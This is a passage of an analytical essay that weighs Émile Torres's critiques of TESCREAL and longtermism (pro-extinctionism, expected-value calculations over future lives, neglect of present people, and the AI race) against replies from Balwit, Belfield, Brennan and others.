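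This seems a fair account of where some of the ideas came from. It also helps explain why several leaders of AI companies are building something they say could end the world. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and co-founded OpenAI the same year. Someone who saw only the danger would have stayed away. But according to Torres's own bioethics article, Altman also said that year that there would be "great companies" before the end came. The prospect of building a great company attracts people who have never heard of extropianism, so it is hard to say how much of the AI race would have happened without the ideology.

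Brennan, writing in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, thinks that the acronym is useful but that Torres misuses it. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will decide much of the future, just as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. According to Brennan, Torres wrongly treats common assumptions as a single creed, as if anyone who accepted one of the seven ideologies had to accept them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

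This objection seriously weakens TESCREAL as an explanation of what people do. If the same ideology leads one man to demand a ban and another to demand full speed, it can't explain why they differ. The objection weakens the historical claim less, since two people can draw opposite conclusions from a tradition that shaped them both.

Brennan also complains that Torres treats strange thought experiments as if people had acted on them, and concludes that the dispute is "entirely and exclusively" about which utopia we should want. On this view, Torres is also a utopian, who has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation and is vague about what would happen to premature babies who need incubators. Torres should say what would happen to them. But the dispute can't be exclusively about utopias, because Torres also denies that people who are never born lose anything, and one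 can hold that view while liking technologies such as incubators, solar panels and rockets.

### Whether the outlook favours human extinction

In 2025 and 2026 Torres made a more serious charge, that this outlook is a form of pro-extinctionism. The charge depends on what "humanity" means. The term can be defined narrowly as *Homo sapiens*, or broadly enough to include our successors, as Bostrom defines it. Greaves and MacAskill likewise include any descendants "with at least comparable moral status", even if they are not biological.

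In the bioethics article, Torres shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose an ASI kills every member of our species. If it has a moral status at least equal to ours and counts as our descendant, then human extinction has not occurred on Greaves and MacAskill's definition. Torres acknowledges that a longtermist could still call the killing of 8 billion people a horrible catastrophe. But two people may both say that we should avoid human extinction when one wants to preserve our species and the other is working to replace it.

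Other writers have recently used the term "AI successionism" for the view that AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand over the world to it even if we die out. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term makes pro-extinctionism look like a fringe position. Successionists want to build separate AIs that displace us. Most of the people Torres calls TESCREALists reject that because they want to become posthuman themselves, for example by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Torres regards this as a disagreement among pro-extinctionists about who should replace us.

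The evidence for successionism itself is mostly anecdotal but hard to dismiss. In *Digital Eugenics*, Torres cites Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, who says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humans. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco on "AI and the Future After Humankind". The evidence about the larger group is weaker. When a New York Times columnist asked Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes. Altman has signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but also that they carry risks.

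None of these three men says that our species ought to disappear, and Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say so in public. Torres therefore distinguishes a "replacement view" from a "coexistence view", on which posthumans should exist alongside us. Torres argues that coexistence would not last, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would take up resources they could put to better use, so they would have no reason to keep us.

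The worry that coexistence would not last is reasonable, given what we have done to animals that were in our way. But people who favour coexistence don't favour extinction just because they are wrong about whether it would last. They are risking everyone else's lives, which is a serious accusation but a different one from favouring extinction. Torres also assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them, although people who hope for posthumans usually hope they would be kinder than we are.

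Balwit's earlier defence of transhumanism also applies here: transhumanism extends what medicine already does to make people healthier and longer-lived, and future people should be free to take it up or not. If all our descendants took it up over thousands of years, *Homo sapiens* might come to an end without anybody being killed or prevented from having children. Palaeontologists call something like this pseudoextinction, when a species disappears because it has changed into another. Calling both Benatar and transhumanists "pro-extinctionist" hides the fact that they want opposite things, since Benatar wants a world with nobody in it and a transhumanist wants one with as much happy life as possible.

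Torres argues that a copy of your mind would not be you. If it were, and someone made two copies and destroyed one, you would be both alive and dead, which makes no sense. On this view, people who upload themselves die and leave a replacement. If Torres is right, uploading is closer to successionism than its supporters think. The argument does not apply to someone who keeps their body and lives to 300.

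Torres takes the charge furthest in *AI Safety, Explained*, calling the traditional aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres argues that an aligned ASI is one that does not cause an existential catastrophe, and that an existential catastrophe is any failure to reach a posthuman utopia. On this argument, an aligned ASI would bring about that utopia, and our species would not survive it. This definition of existential catastrophe leaves out sudden extinction, which Bostrom's 2002 definition also covers. Many researchers also use "aligned" for a system that does what people intend, whatever that is. The argument may describe what Yudkowsky once hoped for, but applied to the whole field, it would class him as an advocate of human extinction even though he campaigns to stop AI from killing everyone.

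### Money and influence

Torres has more reason to care about these ideas because powerful people believe them. In the Aeon essay, Torres wrote that longtermism might be one of the most influential ideologies that few people outside elite universities and Silicon Valley had heard of. Evidence of this influence then came largely from donors. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype with an estimated fortune of $900 million, had given large sums to Bostrom's institute.

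The Future of Humanity Institute employee answered that Musk and Thiel had not given much. Only about $1.5 million of Musk's money had reached the institute, and Thiel had given well over $1 million to a group working on AI risk, which was still modest for a billionaire. Balwit put all longtermist spending at roughly $200 million a year, compared with the roughly $60 billion the world spends on ice cream. Torres instead cited the $46.1 billion committed to effective altruism as a whole, which also covers causes such as global poverty. Balwit estimated that donors engaged with longtermist ideas had committed about $20 billion, enough to fund a hundred years of longtermist spending at the 2021 rate.

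Torres also complains in *A harmful idea* that this money discourages dissent, because critics don't get grants, and that three colleagues dropped joint projects, fearing it would hurt their careers. Balwit replies that longtermists invite critics to speak and often criticise one another. This answers the charge of closed-mindedness better than the complaint about grants.

By 2026 the argument from small donations was out of date. Some of the committed wealth had vanished when effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in fraud, but people from the same circles were now running very valuable companies. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" on the grounds that Amodei was one of the first effective altruists. Torres predicted in September that the company's IPO would bring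 the movement billions.

Charities receive nothing from a company's stock market flotation until shareholders decide to donate, and the effective altruists among them might well choose malaria nets. Torres's argument about people is stronger than the one about money. In 2021 longtermists had to persuade the heads of technology companies to take an interest in their ideas. Five years later, a man whom Torres counts among the first effective altruists was running one of the largest AI companies.

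## Whether longtermism excuses neglect or harm of people alive today

Rich and powerful people now take an interest in longtermism, and Torres thinks that if they acted on it, they would neglect people alive today and might even be willing to harm them. Torres bases both charges on calculations in which a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth as much as saving an enormous number of lives.

### The calculations

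Greaves and MacAskill suppose that "only" 10¹⁴ people are still to come and that we can reduce the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸). Since 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶, they conclude that this reduction is worth as much as saving a million lives.

In the Current Affairs essay, Torres turns this into a choice between two buttons. The first saves a million living people. The second slightly raises the probability that 10¹⁴ unborn people will come to exist. On the total view, if we rank options by expected value, the two are equally good, and Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin. Torres hopes that the rest of us wouldn't. If the second button works by preventing extinction, it also saves, in expectation, 80 of the 8 billion people alive today. On a person-affecting view, the choice is therefore between saving a million people and saving 80.

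Bostrom's 2013 paper contains a more extreme calculation, which gives a 1 per cent chance to a future with 10⁵⁴ life-years, lived by emulations of human brains on computers. Bostrom equates this with 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, but Torres describes it as 10⁵⁴ conscious beings, which overstates the population by a factor of 100. A 1 per cent chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Bostrom then imagines cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, which should be worth 10³⁰ lives. He prints a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰, so he understates his own result by a factor of 10 billion. Neither error affects the argument, since any of these numbers would far exceed the present population.

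Torres mainly rejects the premise that creating a happy person is worth as much as saving one. Merely giving possible people less weight would not be enough. If a possible life counted for a hundredth of an actual one, the first button would win by a million to about 10,000, but Bostrom's 10³⁰ would still be 10²⁸.

In *A harmful idea*, Torres adds that some physicists have speculated about escaping the death of our universe into a neighbouring one. The future population could then be infinite, and Torres thinks longtermists should put infinity into their calculations. But any chance of an infinite future has infinite expected value, even if we halve that chance, so longtermists could no longer use expected value to show that more safety is better than less.

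Other critics reject different premises. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, attacks longtermism's consequentialist core. Someone who agrees with her could accept that the second button has the higher expected value and still refuse to press it. Others object to fanaticism, which in decision theory means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any certain but modest good. In the usual example, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today. However little you trust him, he can name a reward big enough to make the expected value favourable.

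Fanaticism is hard to accept, but so are the obvious ways of avoiding it. For example, we could ignore all probabilities below some threshold, say one in a million. But then we would turn down each of two million precautions that cut a risk by one in two million, even if together they would remove it.

In *Response to Torres’ The Case Against Longtermism*, a reply to a short book Torres wrote before the two essays, Belfield (2021) thinks longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. Ord put the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and Belfield suggests that good policies could cut it by 1 to 10 per cent. Even cutting that risk by one hundredth would save about 13 million living people in expectation, if the catastrophe would have killed everyone. This is a good argument for working on existential risk, but it does little to support strong longtermism, because it works just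 as well for someone who cares only about people alive today.

Torres could also have questioned the size of the future. In *A harmful idea* they put the probability of extinction this century at perhaps 15 to 25 per cent and expect it to grow. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent a century, humanity could expect to last about four more centuries, with about 40 billion births. Greaves and MacAskill's cut in risk would then be worth about 400 future lives instead of a million. A longtermist would answer that we might permanently reduce the risk. Bostrom estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years, and even a 1 per cent chance of that would bring the expected number back up to 10¹⁴.

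### Climate change, poverty and "mere ripples"

Ord estimated in 2020 that climate change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the following century, and that unaligned AI had a 1 in 10 chance. These were personal judgements, and Ord stressed how poorly we understand the chance of extreme warming. But someone who accepted his figures and cared only about existential risk would worry a hundred times as much about AI as about climate change.

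Torres tentatively agrees with Ord that climate change is unlikely to stop humanity from eventually colonising space and simulating vast numbers of people. But Torres objects to a framework that makes existential risk the top priority and then defines it so that a disaster on the scale of climate change probably doesn't count.

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) shows the attitude Torres criticises. Bostrom calls global warming a huge harm in absolute terms, but notes that world GDP grew by about 3,700 per cent in the twentieth century, and expects other influences on growth to far outweigh the economic effects of warming in the twenty-first. He may be right about total output, but its growth would not help the 18 million people in Bangladesh who, Torres points out, may have to leave their homes by 2050.

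Balwit's reply is about where an extra dollar would do the most good. In 2021 philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to climate work, and governments and companies were spending hundreds of billions, while longtermist causes received about $200 million. An extra $100 million would have increased longtermist spending by half and climate philanthropy by at most 2 per cent. So a longtermist could consistently give to pandemic prevention while wanting society to spend far more on the climate, which Balwit says almost all longtermists want.

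Torres's line-by-line reply stops before this argument. In the part they did answer, they deny saying that longtermists don't care about climate change at all, and point to Bostrom's warning that altruism is too scarce to "fritter" away.

Balwit's argument seems a good defence of how longtermists spent a small budget in 2021, though it weakens as the budget grows. It also doesn't remove the conflict with spending on global poverty. In a 2020 interview that Torres quotes, Greaves said there was a clear place for transferring resources to the global poor, but that "longtermist thought suggests that something else may be better still". If donors agree with her, some money that would have bought malaria nets will go to AI safety instead. Torres believes effective altruists are already moving in this direction, and finds it unsettling that poor people will get left behind again.

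The charge about past atrocities rests on Bostrom's 2002 paper, where he calls the worst disasters in history, though tragic for the people affected, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres takes these disasters to include the world wars and the Holocaust. In 2013 Bostrom made the point again with a graph of world population, on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust "scarcely register". He wanted to show that an existential catastrophe would differ from these events in more than scale, because it would also destroy the future.

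He is right about the graph, but a population graph shows how many people are alive, and the Holocaust was no less terrible because the world's population kept growing. Torres adds that such comparisons give longtermists a "moral excuse" to dismiss future atrocities. That doesn't follow from the comparison itself, since an atrocity is no less bad because something else would be far worse. But Torres's worry is reasonable when people have to choose which of the two to prevent.

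### Three disputed quotations

Balwit accuses Torres of quoting selectively. For example, Torres quotes Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", and leaves out the start of the sentence, "For standard utilitarians". In the full sentence, Bostrom is working out what one moral theory implies. Torres answers that they are criticising positions, not people, but that doesn't help here, because a reader who hasn't seen the condition can't tell what the position is.

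Bostrom does make a more qualified claim himself. In the 2013 paper, he suggests that people who want to benefit humanity impartially should treat reducing existential risk as "a dominant consideration", although he adds that there are other moral ends.

The remark about frittering comes from the same passage, and Torres changes it slightly. The Current Affairs essay says we must not fritter away our limited resources for reducing existential risk on "feel-good projects", while Bostrom wrote about frittering away "unrestricted altruism". Bostrom didn't mention poverty, but Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work inspired much of effective altruism, took him to mean donations to the global poor, as Torres did, and called this "harsh language". Torres's reading of the remark is therefore fair despite the change in wording.

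In the second disputed passage, Bostrom calls a collapse of global civilisation from which humanity recovers "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, which Torres does not quote, he writes of this collapse and an existential catastrophe that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". The omission makes Bostrom sound indifferent to billions of deaths, which he isn't. Torres replies that the words "unimaginably bad" barely affect Bostrom's thinking, whereas "existential risk" and maxipok shape much of it. This is a good reply, because someone who followed only maxipok would care about a recoverable collapse only if it made an existential catastrophe more likely.

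The third passage comes from Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead writes that saving lives in rich countries may have larger ripple effects, because those countries have more innovation and more productive workers. It therefore seems plausible to him that saving a life there is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. The Current Affairs essay quotes this at length, including the "other things being equal" condition and his statement that the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards.

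Balwit objects that this omits context. Beckstead thinks the two lives have the same value in themselves, and other things are not equal, because saving a life costs much less in poor countries. Suppose it costs $5,000 in a poor country and $500,000 in a rich one. Beckstead's argument would favour the rich country only if saving a life there did more than 100 times as much good overall. Balwit adds that Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to global poverty charities as a graduate student on about $20,000 a year.

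This context shows that Beckstead was not telling anyone to stop helping the poor. Torres accepts that, but thinks a theory that favours the rich even in principle has gone badly wrong, just as a theory would have if it required killing babies except for practical considerations. The analogy seems too strong. In a pandemic we might vaccinate nurses first because they can save others, without thinking that nurses matter more. But Beckstead's reason is economic productivity, and Torres points out that many poor countries are poor partly because of colonialism. If we rank people by how productive their countries are, people who are poor because of past injustice lose out a second time.

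Torres connects the passage with white supremacy as the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley uses the term, to mean a social system that keeps white people in a privileged position, whatever its members believe. Torres says they concluded this after sending Beckstead's whole chapter to a professor who studies white supremacy. Belfield answers that longtermists are not committed to giving money to the rich. He says they might fund scientists in rich countries, but for the sake of future generations, who have no vote or voice. He finds it ironic that people who speak for the voiceless are accused of white supremacy.

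In Ansley's sense, the charge of white supremacy is about effects, so Belfield's answer doesn't settle it, though it would settle a charge about motives. Torres would have to show that longtermists actually move resources away from poor people, most of whom are not white, and one passage in a thesis doesn't show that. Most readers will also understand "white supremacy" as a belief that white people are superior, so they will think Torres is accusing Beckstead of holding that belief, which Torres has no evidence for.

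### Whether the stakes could justify mass killing

Torres takes their best-known example of harm from *Here Be Dragons*, a book by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In Häggström's hypothetical scenario, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström writes that a president who took Bostrom's argument to heart might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

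Even with Greaves and MacAskill's low figure of 10¹⁴ people still to come, a one-in-a-million risk to them amounts to 100 million expected lives, more than Germany's population of about 83 million. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, the same risk amounts to 8,000 expected lives.

The Future of Humanity Institute employee who replied to Torres thinks the president would be mistaken even by longtermist standards. The strike would remove one threat but might create others, above all a wider nuclear war. It would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, which seems very likely. This answers Häggström's example as he describes it, but most people think the strike would be wrong even if it reduced the risk of extinction overall, and the reply gives no reason to think so.

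Belfield correctly points out that every form of consequentialism faces this objection, and that longtermists don't have to be consequentialists. A longtermist can accept side constraints, which limit what we may do to people however good the results, and can apply the large numbers only to questions such as where to donate. But the problem is worse for a longtermist who rejects such constraints than for an ordinary utilitarian. An ordinary utilitarian needs a real emergency to justify killing millions of people, whereas someone who counts 10⁵² future lives could justify it by a tiny change in the odds that those lives will exist.

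Balwit also appeals to moral uncertainty. Longtermists give some weight to several moral theories, which should discourage extreme actions that only one theory supports. Whether it does depends on how they combine the theories. If they multiply their confidence in each theory by the stakes under that theory, the total view will usually win even if they think it is probably false, because only under the total view are 10⁵² lives at stake. The problem of fanaticism then recurs in the choice between moral theories. It would be safer to refuse to do anything that is wrong according to several plausible theories.

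Balwit's argument about the literature is stronger. Torres wrote in Aeon that some longtermists embrace fanaticism. Balwit objects that Torres cites only one paper and ignores several that treat fanaticism as a serious problem. Balwit also says that Bostrom was among the first longtermists to warn against relying on expected value alone.

Bostrom has nevertheless discussed force and surveillance himself. In his 2002 paper, he recommends keeping preemptive military action available as a last resort, for cases where failing to act would very probably lead to an existential catastrophe, a far higher threshold than one chance in a million. In a later paper on what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, he considers global mass surveillance as a defence against technologies that would let almost anyone cause a disaster. Belfield replies that the dangers so far have come mostly from armies and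 large companies, so watching everybody else would bring little benefit and greatly reduce liberty. The objection is sensible for now, but if individuals could one day make a deadly virus at home, longtermists would have to decide how much liberty they would give up.

According to Balwit, Häggström resents the way Torres has used his example, because he supports longtermism. Torres noted in Aeon that Häggström generally speaks well of longtermism, and called this perplexing. But someone can accept a view and still worry about what politicians would do with it. A supporter's warning is also harder to attribute to hostility.

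Singer's position is similar. In a passage that Torres quotes in *A harmful idea*, Singer credits Torres with pointing out that longtermism can shrink current problems "to almost nothing", while giving a rationale for "doing almost anything" to improve our chances of surviving long enough to spread beyond Earth. He makes an exception for extinction itself, which he evidently doesn't think longtermists exaggerate in the same way. As a utilitarian, he also can't share Crary's objection to judging actions by their results.

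### Whether the pursuit of technology defeats itself

Torres argues that longtermism is also self-defeating. They say the chance of human extinction in any given century was negligible two centuries ago, and that technology has since made it large. Bostrom and Ord agree that nearly all the risk now comes from human activity. Yet on Bostrom's definition, we must eventually reach technological maturity or suffer an existential catastrophe, so we have to develop the technologies most likely to kill us. The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism* sides with Torres, arguing that a justified concern about existential risk is turning into a way to perpetuate the system that created the risks.

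Part of the attraction of superintelligence is that it might remove other dangers. Jaan Tallinn has said that if we get AI right, all the other risks become much more manageable. But on Ord's 2020 figures, AI would add more risk this century than it could remove. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the total risk at 1 in 6, which leaves about 1 in 15 for everything else. Tallinn could answer that a friendly superintelligence would also protect every later century.

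But longtermists have little reason to hurry. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of a century loses one ten-millionth of it. On the total view, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than 0.00001 of a percentage point. Bostrom's definition rules out stopping for ever but allows a very long pause.

Balwit replied in 2021 that longtermists could not stop technology on their own. Many would slow it down if they could, Balwit argued, but a general halt was deeply implausible without a disaster, and longtermists who called for one would lose the chance to steer technology's development. Steering meant developing protective technologies before dangerous ones and working with the safety teams at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

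By late 2026 nobody had halted the development of advanced AI, so Balwit has been right about that so far. It is much less clear that steering has worked, because the same companies have built far more capable systems and the methods for controlling them are still imperfect. Balwit could say that things would have gone worse without longtermists on the inside, while Torres could say that longtermists helped to start the race and now run one of the leading competitors. It is hard to know who is right without knowing how fast the other companies would have gone without longtermists. People in the same tradition, including Yudkowsky, now also openly demand a halt, so it may have been a mistake to give up on the idea so early.

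Torres wants to slow or stop this technology too, but is sceptical of Yudkowsky's confident prediction that it would kill everyone. This is consistent with *A harmful idea*, in which Torres estimated the chance of extinction from every cause at 15 to 25 per cent. Torres can oppose building an ASI without being confident of doom, because even a 2 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths, all among people already alive.
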